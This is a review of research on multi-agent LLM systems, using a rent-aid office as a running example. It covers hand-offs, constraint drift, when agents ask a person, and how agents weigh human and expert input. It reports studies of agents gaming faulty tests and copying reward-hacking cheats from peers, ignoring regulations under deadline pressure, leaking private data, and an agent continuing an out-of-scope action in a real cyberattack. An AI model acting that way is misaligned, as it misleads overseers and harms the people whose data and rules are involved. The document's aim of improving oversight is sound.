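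*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies in which agents lost constraints without any attacker. In one on financial rules, the loss of policy facts was zero when a single agent did the work and 85% when an orchestrator delegated it. Another found that summaries kept facts but dropped the restrictions on how agents could use them. Putting the hand-off into a structured format did not reliably help. For example, an orchestrator might fill in a privacy field with "noted" instead of stating the restriction.

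### Constraint drift

Hand-offs are one part of a wider problem that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call constraint drift. They define it as the loss of a safety constraint's force over the course of a system's work. By their account, a constraint has force if four things are true:

- It is available when an agent acts.
- It is tied to the authority under which the agent acts.
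- Someone or something can check the action's effect against it.
- A person can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

The privacy limit could stop being followed at several points. A summary might leave it out of the agents' memory. The researcher might receive permission to read the totals but pass on a broader permission to "use the files". An agent might include household details in a message to another. The log might show that someone opened a file but not who allowed it. The agents might also relax the limit because the work goes faster without it.

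A clean final report can hide all of these failures. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private information in health care, finance, law and business. Private information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in the internal messages or shared memory of 68.8%. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9% but left the internal rate unchanged. When a program checked every recorded message, memory entry and output, the internal rate fell to 4.6%.

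This was a replay, so the program removed information from messages that agents had already sent. Live agents might have asked again, phrased the information differently or failed at the task. In a follow-up test, the strictest policy also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. More selective policies kept that information but left forbidden disclosures in 1.7% of runs. The result is still strong evidence that a manager can't judge privacy from the finished draft alone.

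Li and colleagues propose storing each critical constraint outside the conversation, with its scope, its expiry date and a condition that a program can check before an action goes ahead. They accept that vague norms will still need human judgement. They also accept that checking every step would make the system too slow, so they would check only actions with serious consequences, such as deleting files, disclosing data or passing on authority. In the rent-aid office, the program would check requests for household records but not every sentence in the draft.

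### The example of other agents

An agent can break a rule even when it has been given the exact rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation covered purchases from suppliers without an environmental certificate, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. In some runs, the user mentioned what had happened at another office.

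News that the other office had paid a fine raised compliance sharply in some models. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the regulation carried only a small fine. News that the other office had ignored the regulation without being punished had a smaller effect, significantly lowering compliance in only two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. The agents knew of the other office only from a sentence in a message, so the experiment shows how they respond to news about others rather than to other agents at work.

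A deadline had a stronger effect than any example. When the user needed a delivery sooner than the certified suppliers could manage, the fine was small, and the regulation was worded as information rather than as a command, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. Across the experiments, the models mentioned the regulation in their reasoning in 96% of 6,743 violations. So a manager who searches the agents' messages for "privacy" would learn very little about whether the agents respected it.

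In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested more directly how agents influence one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

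When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The evidence suggests that agents copy both because acceptance looks like permission and because the cheat shows them a method that works. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents still copied the method.

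In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Warnings worked better if they came early, before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the shared record made almost no difference. An office should therefore send warnings directly to the agents rather than leave them in a file.

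A further experiment suggests that hand-offs can also stop bad habits. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Handing work to a fresh agent can therefore be useful after agents have gone wrong, provided the new agent still receives the limits.

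Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming tasks with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result doesn't show that the whole model family is safe, since by Vaid's account the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that cheating spread from small models to stronger ones.

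Similar reasoning has appeared outside experiments. Redwood Research quotes an agent in a real cyberattack that recognised an action was out of scope but continued because its peers were doing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that such agents may have been misbehaving before they met their peers, so it is unclear how strongly the peers influenced them.

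### Handing over the rent-aid privacy limit

Suppose the critic asks whether a draft rule turns away tenants who don't speak English. The case files list each applicant's language, but the manager's privacy rule allows only totals that cover at least ten households. The critic reports the conflict, and the planner has to pass the task to the researcher. A bad hand-off might read: "Check the effect on tenants who don't speak English. The case files have the language data. Privacy approval is pending, so be careful with names. The draft is due on Friday."

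This text mentions privacy, approval and names, but an agent could follow it and still open every file. The table compares it with a hand-off that keeps the limit in force.

| Field | Bad hand-off | Good hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | "Be careful with names." | "Stopped: do not open, search or request any household record." |
| Unmet condition | "Privacy approval is pending." | "The manager has not approved household records for this check. Approval for an earlier task does not count." |
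| Responsible person | None | "Only the manager can lift this stop, through the approval screen." |
| Permitted fallback | None | "Use totals by language that cover at least ten households. List the languages this leaves out and send the list to the manager." |

The good version also rules out two of the excuses from the experiments: an old approval and a duty that belongs to nobody in particular. It leaves out the deadline, which the researcher doesn't need in order to decide whether it may open the files.

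The planner shouldn't have to rewrite these fields for each agent. The office can keep them in a separate file that every agent receives unchanged, along with the manager's original words. Chen and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a condition that a program could check. The program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for an AI checker that was given the same material. These figures come from a small model, and some runs included deliberate tampering.

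The remaining unsafe decisions came from errors in the list, since they disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct one. The manager can therefore help most by checking the list against the original guidance once, before the agents start. That takes a few minutes, whereas checking every later message for a lost restriction could take all day.

The record also has to change when the manager makes a decision. If the manager allows a staff member to check the language data, the record should show who approved it, for which task and until when. Otherwise the researcher may keep waiting for an approval that has already come, or the planner may treat it as permission to open the files for any other task.

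## Choosing when the agents should ask a person

The manager's stop conditions tell the agents when to stop and ask in some cases, such as when a task seems to need a household's record. But the conditions don't cover most of the agents' doubts. The researcher may be unsure whether last year's applications include duplicates, or whether another city's income limit applies before or after tax. Asking about every doubt would save the manager no work, but if the agents never ask, errors like the 2,600 households go straight into the draft.

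Agents can ask a person at fixed checkpoints, when their confidence falls below a threshold, when they disagree with each other, or when a model trained to decide when to ask triggers a question. Each is a way to guess whether the person's answer would help enough to justify the interruption.

### When a question is worth asking

For a single question, let a be the probability that the agents' answer is right and h the probability that the manager's is. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let k be the cost of asking, on the same scale. A k of 0.10 means that the office would accept ten interruptions to turn one wrong answer into a right one. If the agents don't ask, the expected value is a. If they do, it is h − k. They should therefore ask when

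h − a > k

Suppose the manager would be right with probability 0.85 and asking carries a penalty of 0.10. The agents should then ask only if their own probability of being right is below 0.75. If it is 0.70, asking raises the probability of being right by 0.15, which is more than the penalty. If it is 0.80, asking raises it by only 0.05, so the agents should go ahead alone, even though the manager is more likely to be right.

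If a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm and the interruption takes the same time, k falls to 0.01, and the agents should ask unless they are at 0.84 or above. k rises if the manager is busy or the other agents have to wait for the reply.

Both probabilities are specific to each question, so the question the agents are least certain about isn't always the best one to ask. On a difficult point of tax law, the agents might be at 0.55 and the manager at 0.60, a difference too small to justify interrupting the manager. On whether a housing association files its applications twice, the agents might be at 0.75 and the manager at 0.98. A rule based only on the agents' doubts would send the tax question first.

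### Fixed checkpoints

With a fixed checkpoint, the agents stop after a set number of steps, or before a certain kind of action, and a person looks at the work. This requires no estimate of a or h and is predictable and easy to build, but it interrupts the manager when nothing is wrong and may miss an error that arises between checkpoints.

Checkpoints seem to be common in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The original study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), let respondents skip questions, so the 68% is based on 60 systems and the 74% on 31. Respondents could also name several evaluation methods, so the 74% includes systems that also used other methods.

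Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and AI events in 2025, and some of the systems were still pilots. Their figures show that many teams limited how far agents could go without a person, but they don't show that ten steps is a good interval. In interviews, the teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, plans were unpredictable and delays mattered.

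Some of the teams also used a more selective method, in which an AI judge scored its confidence in each response and the low-scoring responses went to experts. The experts also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, a team couldn't tell how often its system is confidently wrong.

The timing of a checkpoint matters because errors often start early. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence.

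A contradiction of this kind could be a reason to ask a person. In the rent-aid office, the researcher's count of 1,900 contradicts the figure of 2,600 long before the writer starts the draft. But agents that overlook a contradiction won't ask about it, so a separate agent or program would have to check for contradictions. All 95 runs in the study had failed, so it can't show how many false alarms such checks would raise in runs that were going well.

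### Confidence thresholds

With a confidence threshold, the agents ask only when their estimate of a is below a set value. If the manager's accuracy is always 0.85 and the cost of asking is always 0.10, the threshold is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. This threshold works if answers given with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. If the agents report 95% confidence on every task, they will never ask.

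Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a way to set the threshold from past cases instead. They tested it on 16 systems, each a single agent that answered questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Every system completed 750 cases and stated its confidence in each answer. The procedure then had three steps:

1. On half of the cases, find the threshold that sends the fewest answers to a reviewer while the final results reach the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points.
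2. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half.
3. Approve the system only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability still meets the target.

If u is the share of answers that nobody reviews and p is the accuracy of those answers, then

reliability = u × p + (1 − u) × h

where h is now the reviewer's success rate on the answers sent for review. The table compares two systems of nearly equal accuracy at a target of 76%.

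| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 68.1% | 60.1% |
| Answers sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers (calculated from the formula) | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

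Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence is a better guide to which answers are wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence identified wrong answers, so an office that chooses a system on accuracy alone can't count on it to flag its wrong answers for review.

Wang and colleagues cite the two review rates as evidence that the burden of oversight can be measured. The rates measure how many answers go to review, but not how well the review works, because nobody reviewed any answers in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They point out that the answers sent for review may be harder than average, so a real reviewer could do worse. The margin for lower reviewer accuracy is large with Sonnet 5 and much smaller with GPT-5.4.

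The gap between the two review rates is also a rough measure, because a system that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds, and the nearest one may send far more answers to review than necessary. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had equal accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen had to send 61.9% of its answers to review and MiniMax only 33.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every answer to review.

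Across the range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the first step's margin passed on the second half of the cases, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. An office that picks a threshold because it worked on last month's questions should expect it to do worse next month.

### Learning when to defer

A designer can also train agents to choose for themselves. Deferral means that the agents ask a person instead of settling a question on their own. HILA, short for Human-In-the-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration, is a system by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, that trains a group of agents to do this. In the main experiments, three agents work for three rounds. In each round, an agent sees the question, its own last answer and the other agents' answers, and chooses one of three actions:

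- **Evaluate:** endorse an answer that another agent has already proposed.
- **Create:** write a new answer from scratch.
- **Defer:** ask the expert and adopt the expert's answer.

The results go to all the agents for the next round. During training, each action earns a reward of 1 if it leads to a right answer and 0 if it doesn't, minus any penalty for that action. Evaluating has no penalty, creating has a small one, and deferring has a larger one. Yang and colleagues tried penalties of 0.05 to 0.2 for creating and 0.1 to 0.5 for deferring.

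The training program tries all three actions in the same situation and compares each reward with their average. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 for creating and 0.20 for deferring. If only the expert would be right, the rewards are 0 for evaluating, −0.05 for creating and 0.80 for deferring. The average is 0.25, so deferring is 0.55 above it, and the agent becomes more likely to defer in similar situations. If all three actions would give a right answer, the rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0.80, and deferring is 0.12 below the average. Over many questions, this pushes the agents towards the rule above, since deferring brings a higher reward only if the expert's advantage exceeds the extra penalty.

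A second kind of training uses the questions that agents defer to the expert. The system saves each question with the expert's reasoning and answer, and the model later trains on these examples. The agents should then need to ask less often.

With agents running on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, HILA scored 89.86% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 84.89% for the best competing method. During training, deferrals fell from 29% to 17% of the agents' choices. The "human" expert was another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, and the competing methods had no such helper, so the result is weaker evidence for teaching agents when to ask than it may seem.

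The separate training stages show where the gain came from. AMC contains math contest problems, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU | Deferrals on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method, no helper | 84.89% | 20.48% | 69.89% | None |
| HILA before training | 88.15% | 33.33% | 68.30% | 29% |
| HILA after learning when to defer | 88.38% | 32.50% | 70.47% | 26% |
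| HILA after also learning from the expert's answers | 89.86% | 35.83% | 73.62% | 17% |
| Ordinary debate with the fully trained model, no helper | 88.93% | 21.69% | 69.57% | None |

Learning when to defer did little by itself for HILA's accuracy on two of the three test sets, though it did avoid some questions. HILA led by five points on GSM8K, and 3.3 of those points were there before any training. Learning when to defer added 0.2 points, and learning from the answers added 1.5. On MMLU, learning when to defer added 2.2 points while deferrals fell from 19% to 15%, but accuracy on AMC fell slightly.

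In the last row, agents that used the fully trained model in an ordinary debate, with nobody to ask, came within a point of HILA on GSM8K. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the training included GSM8K's own training problems. On the harder AMC problems, the same debate scored 14 points below HILA, so access to a helper still mattered. The researchers could isolate the value of good timing by letting agents in a debate call the same helper equally often, but at random.

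The 17% also understates how often the agents would interrupt someone. Three agents each choose once in each of three rounds, which makes nine choices per question, so 17% comes to about 1.5 deferrals per question. A person could answer once for the whole group, but might still be asked about most of the questions.

Learning from a person's answers works better for questions of fact than for questions of value. Once the manager has explained that a housing association files every application twice, the agents shouldn't have to ask again. But if they learn in the same way from the manager's decision about which family comes first, they may stop asking about decisions the manager meant to keep making.

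### People disagree about when to step in

HILA's designers could score each deferral because their test questions have an answer key. For open-ended work, a designer might instead have people mark the moments when someone should have stepped in, and train or test a system against those marks. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, found that people may not agree on which moments to mark.

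Three trained annotators read the record of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug. Each worked alone, following the same written instructions, and marked any action where they thought the agent should have paused, reconsidered its approach or said what was unclear to it. One annotator marked 8 actions, another 6 and the third 15. No action was marked by all three, and only 6 were marked by two.

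Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ):

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When annotators judged whether an action needed any intervention, their observed disagreement (Dₒ) was 0.2738 and the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) was 0.2874, giving an alpha of 0.047. One pair of annotators agreed fairly well, while another pair did worse than chance.

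The figure comes from one run and three people, so it could easily differ elsewhere. The measure is also strict, because it counts two supervisors as disagreeing if they would stop the agent one action apart, even though either interruption might have fixed the same problem. Still, the result is a good reason not to tune a system to one supervisor's sense of timing.

The automatic triggers in the study did no better. One added up signs of difficulty into a "frustration" score and signaled for a pause whenever the score was high. Across five runs, it fired on 39% to 80% of all actions, because the score stayed up once it had risen. Modgil later explained in a correction that the program could not register a recovery, so the frequent alarms reflect the program's design rather than the agents' difficulties. An AI judge running on GPT-5.4-mini never called for an intervention. GPT-5.4 rarely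 did so when it saw only the last few steps. It did so more often with the full record, but at a much higher cost.

An office can avoid part of this problem by choosing triggers that anyone can recognise, such as a missing approval or two conflicting counts. For other triggers, it can check whether asking improved the answer, which doesn't require supervisors to agree on the ideal moment to ask.

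### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Agents in a group may disagree, which is a signal that a single agent can't provide. The office should record their answers before they discuss the question, because a disagreement like the one over the household count may disappear during the debate.

Agents can also lose information when they discuss a case. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested a group of agents on uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of the cases, which the study attributes to facts dropping out of the discussion. A final consensus is therefore a weak reason not to ask a person. The figure doesn't show that groups are worse overall, because the test left out the cases that the single model had got wrong, where the group could have done better.

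Agents that genuinely agree on an answer can still disagree about the reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each explains differently how the drug works, and the three explanations can't all be true. A doctor who saw only the shared recommendation would have no reason to look further.

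To measure this, Wang and Yang took about 1,000 medical questions from two test sets and scored how similar in meaning the reasoning was between agents that had chosen the same answer. On the set with more open-ended reasoning, one round of debate lowered the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.769. Contradictions between the agents also seemed to become rarer, but that finding reverses if the roughly 14% of questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate are counted as full of contradictions.

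Wang and Yang changed the instructions so that each agent had to state one claim at a time, name the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. The similarity of the agents' reasoning after debate rose to 0.914, and they wrote about 9% more text. Similar reasoning can still be wrong, but a format like this makes it easier to see what an agreement is based on. If the critic and the writer had to name the fact behind 2,600, both would write "each application is a separate household", and the manager could correct that immediately.

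### Disagreement as a sign of a value question

The rule above doesn't cover value questions because they need a person's authority, but they can look like factual questions. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a preliminary study from 2026, proposes finding them by looking for cases where agents reason in similar ways but reach different conclusions, since the agents may be weighing the same facts by different values.

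Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested the idea more thoroughly on comments that might be hate speech. Five agents ran on one model, each instructed to emphasise harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote out its reasons. A program scored how similar the reasons were in meaning, and counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five chose the same action. Combining the two measures gives four patterns, shown here with examples from the rent-aid office.

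| Reasons | Conclusions | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Two agents use the same count and propose the same income limit | The agents may be able to go ahead alone |
| Different | Same | One argues from the budget and another from other cities' rules, and both propose the same limit | The conclusion holds from more than one perspective |
| Similar | Different | Both note that one family has a newborn and another household faces eviction on Friday, but they rank them differently | A possible conflict of values, for a person to settle |
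| Different | Different | One counts applications and the other counts households | Missing information, ambiguity or noise |

The test used 1,000 comments and measured how well these patterns identified the quarter on which human raters had disagreed most. Given one comment from that quarter and one from the rest, the method ranked the first higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the split in the agents' votes and 61% for a single agent's stated confidence. A classifier trained on human disagreement did about as well, at 73%, but it needed labelled examples.

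This is a modest but useful improvement over counting votes, though it gives only indirect evidence of what the office needs to know. The human raters may have disagreed because they weighed free speech and harm differently, or because a comment lacked context, the rules were unclear or someone was careless. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish these causes.

The similarity score is also weak because, as Wang and Yang note, such scores are poor at detecting negation. "Repeat applications are separate households" and "repeat applications are not separate households" could therefore be scored as similar reasoning with different conclusions. The method would then report a conflict of values when the agents only disagree about a fact. Before passing a dispute to the manager as a value question, a checking agent should try to name a fact that would settle it.

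Wawer and Chudziak also differ from Wang and Yang on the second pattern, different reasons for the same conclusion. Wawer and Chudziak treat it as mildly reassuring, while Wang and Yang treat it as a warning. Which is right depends on whether the reasons are compatible. For example, the budget and other cities' rules can both support the same income limit, but three conflicting accounts of a drug can't all support its use.

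Disagreement among the agents can't reveal a value question on which they happen to agree. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that a group's majority view usually matched the answer its underlying model gave when asked directly. Four agents on the same model might all put families with children first only because that is the model's default answer. The manager should therefore reserve the known value questions for a person from the start and use disagreement to find the ones nobody foresaw. Longer reasoning may be another signal. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), models reasoned at greater length about moderation choices that people also found hard.

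### Sorting the rent-aid office's questions

Suppose the agents have five questions one morning, and asking costs 0.10. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Question | Agents right | Manager right | Gain from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the household count 1,900 or 2,600? | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Which of two rent surveys is more reliable? | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | No |
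| Does another city's income limit apply before tax? | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | No |
| May the researcher open a household's record? | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Always |
| Do families with children come before the households nearest eviction? | No answer key | No answer key | Not measurable | Always |

The last two don't depend on anyone's accuracy. The agents have to ask about the record because only the manager can lift that stop, and about the order of priority because the manager has reserved that decision. If the manager can't answer at once, the agents should leave those tasks and continue with others.

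For the first three, the office needs estimates of how often the agents and the manager are right. It can start with rough guesses and log each question, the agents' answer, the manager's answer and the answer that turned out to be correct. As with the experts' random sample, the log should include a few questions the agents would have settled alone.

The log would also show the person's success rate on the questions that reach them, which Chatrath and colleagues had to assume. If the manager is right on only 65% of disputed counts, the gain in the first row shrinks from 0.35 to 0.05, and the agents should take the dispute to someone who knows the files better. If the manager doesn't have time for all the worthwhile questions, the office can raise k until the remaining ones fit into the day.

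## Bringing a person's judgement into the agents' discussion

The agents have asked the manager to settle the household count. The manager knows about the housing association's duplicate applications and correctly answers 1,900, but two of the three agents have already argued for 2,600, so the answer still has to persuade them. The interruption achieves nothing if they ignore the answer, but agents that accept anything the manager writes will also accept the manager's mistakes.

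### Human judges in a simulated appeal court

In an early test for a master's thesis, *Tipping the Balance*, Triem (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo play judges on a US appeal court, deciding whether to uphold a lower court's ruling. Triem chose five real cases about health care and privacy, removed the names and ran 20 debates on each. In the all-agent version, three agents gave their opinions over three rounds. In the human version, two agents debated with a "Human Judge", whose lines Triem had adapted from the published court opinions. This judge argued for upholding the ruling in half of the debates and against it in the rest. No person took part live, so the human judge could not reply to the agents.

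Agents changed position 43 times in the human version and 23 times in the all-agent version. Each agent could change position twice in a three-round debate, so over 100 debates the two agents in the human version had 400 opportunities and the three in the all-agent version had 600. (The thesis reports 1,200 because it adds another version, in which a single model wrote all three parts.) Agents therefore changed position at 10.8% of opportunities with the human judge and 3.8% without, almost a threefold difference.

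Triem concluded that the models gave human input slightly more weight than AI opinion. The experiment can't show that the word "human" was the reason, because the human judge's lines also came from real legal reasoning, which may have been more convincing. Running some debates with the same text under the label "AI Judge" would have helped separate the two explanations. The amount of disagreement may also have differed. Agents debating among themselves often started with the same opinion and had little reason to change it, whereas the scripted judge took a set side whatever the agents thought. Agents that changed their minds often mentioned the human's opinion, but overall, agents kept their position at about nine out of ten opportunities.

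### What the word "expert" does

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes/no questions, each with a sentence reporting how others had answered but not their arguments. For example, the sentence might report that nine domain experts had all said no. In other runs, it attributed the answers to friends or to other language models. The experts and friends were invented, and the reported answer was chosen at random to be right half the time, so it contained no information about the truth. They used 300 questions from each of three test sets. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine sources had given it.

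| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine other models. Only the label differed between the columns, so it explains the gap of 20 to 25 percentage points. But the figure of 63.9% exaggerates the experts' influence because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any added sentence, the four models got between 13% and 38% of the moral questions wrong.

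For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure how much the sentence changed the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On reading questions, attributing the wrong answer to nine experts multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2,900 (a geometric average), compared with about 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. A model can still give its original answer after a shift of that size if it initially assigned that answer a very high probability.

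In a second experiment, one person and one other model gave opposite answers. The models changed their original answer on only 4% to 13% of questions. Of those changes, 81% to 95% were towards the person's answer when the person was an expert, but only 28% to 40% were when the person was a friend, with most going towards the other model's answer instead.

Those percentages overstate how persuasive the expert was. Each question appeared once with the person right and once with the person wrong, so the person contradicted the model's original answer in half of the trials. The published rates imply that on moral questions, an expert who contradicted the model changed its answer about 21% of the time, and a friend about 5%. On the other two sets, the figures were about 13% and 3%. In all these cases, another AI backed the model's original answer.

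Giving experts more weight is often sensible, since they usually know more. Whether it helps the rent-aid office depends on how often the manager is right when the agents disagree with the manager. Suppose calling the manager an expert makes the agents give way in 20 more yes/no disputes. If the manager is right in 60% of them, 12 answers change from wrong to right and eight change from right to wrong. If the manager is right in only 40%, those numbers are reversed.

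### People among AI peers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions with one correct answer. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then answered each of those questions again after seeing seven scripted wrong answers.

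When the seven answers were labelled as coming from "AI assistants", the models switched to the wrong answer 17.4% of the time. The rate was 11.8% when the label was "human participants" and 13.3% when there was no label. Telling the models to reason before answering lowered the rates to 8.1%, 7.4% and 6.7%, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also tested what happens when one of the seven gives the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models gave the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when all seven AI assistants were wrong, and 20.0% of the time when a human replaced one of them and answered correctly. This is weak evidence that the correct human made things worse, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and the researchers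 made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. When the models used reasoning, the correct human lowered the rate slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%. This second result is probably the better guide, because agents in a debate usually write out their reasons.

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Bajaj and Tiganj | Soffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
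| Human sources | Domain experts or friends | Unnamed participants |
| What the model was told about itself | Nothing about belonging to a group | That it was an AI assistant among AI and human participants |
| Other answers shown | One to nine that agreed, or one human against one AI | Seven, with at most one correct in the human-AI tests |
| Questions | Factual and moral | Only questions with one correct answer |
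| Questions counted | All, including those the model got wrong alone | Only those the model got right alone |

The results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, an ordinary person had no more influence than an AI, and sometimes less. Only people described as experts had more. If the rent-aid manager joins the debate as "a human participant", the agents probably won't give the manager's answer extra weight.

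The office also shouldn't let people claim a title in the text of a message, since anyone could then do so. Soffer and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a wrong majority described as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" (19.6%) than one described as lacking that credential (6.2%). A single unverified description produced this difference. The office's software should add the manager's title after the manager logs in, and agents should ignore any title that appears only in a message.

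In an open discussion, agents may not adopt an expert's judgement even when the expert's title is verified. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of agents scored 8% to 38% below their best member, even when they knew which member that was. The other agents tended to compromise instead of adopting the expert's answer, and larger teams did worse. The experts in that study were AI agents, so a person might fare differently. On the household count, splitting the difference between 1,900 and 2,600 would give 2,250, which neither way of counting supports.

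### Before or after the agents commit

If the manager speaks first, the agents may adopt the manager's answer without working out their own. The office then loses the chance to find out if the manager is wrong. If the manager waits until the debate is over, the agents may already be unanimous.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one of the votes with a vote from a verifier corrected errors before the debate, when a single vote could still tip a divided group. It had no effect after the debate, because one vote can't overturn a unanimous decision.

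The agents' arguments accounted for little of the change, since most of it also occurred when agents reconsidered on their own or saw the others' answers without the reasons. So a manager who finds the group unanimous at the end can't assume that a good argument persuaded the agents.

Recording each agent's answer before the discussion, as Soffer and colleagues also recommend, gives the manager a good time to speak. The manager would see the split and tell all three agents about the duplicate applications before they read one another's answers. If one of them still arrives at 2,600 after checking for duplicates, the manager learns something new from the disagreement.

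The number of correct peers also affects conformity. When nobody had a label and the models answered without reasoning, conformity among the larger models Soffer and colleagues tested (at least 27 billion parameters) fell from 7.1% with no correct peer to 1.3% with three correct peers out of seven. Smaller models changed little until the correct peers were close to a majority. A manager who convinces one agent privately might therefore gain more than one extra vote, but this would also work if the manager were wrong. It is safer to give all the agents the same evidence at the same time.

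If a manager learns of the mistake only after the vote, the office must give the manager the power to set the result aside and order a new count, because casting another vote won't correct it.

### Choosing between two sides without knowing the answer

The manager happened to know about the duplicate applications, but often the person the agents ask will know less about the question than they do. A 2025 NeurIPS position paper, *Position: Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help*, argues that such a person can still help. When agents disagree, a language model summarises the dispute as a choice between two sides. The person picks the side that seems more convincing, and this choice guides the rest of the debate. The abstract reports that these choices led to more accurate answers even when non-experts made them, but it gives no figure.

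Doing better than a coin toss would not be enough to make this worthwhile. Consider only the questions on which the agents disagree. Let m be the share of these that their majority vote gets right, and let q be the share for which one of the two summarised answers is right. Let p be the probability that the person then picks the right one. If the agents adopt the person's choice, it improves accuracy when

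q × p > m

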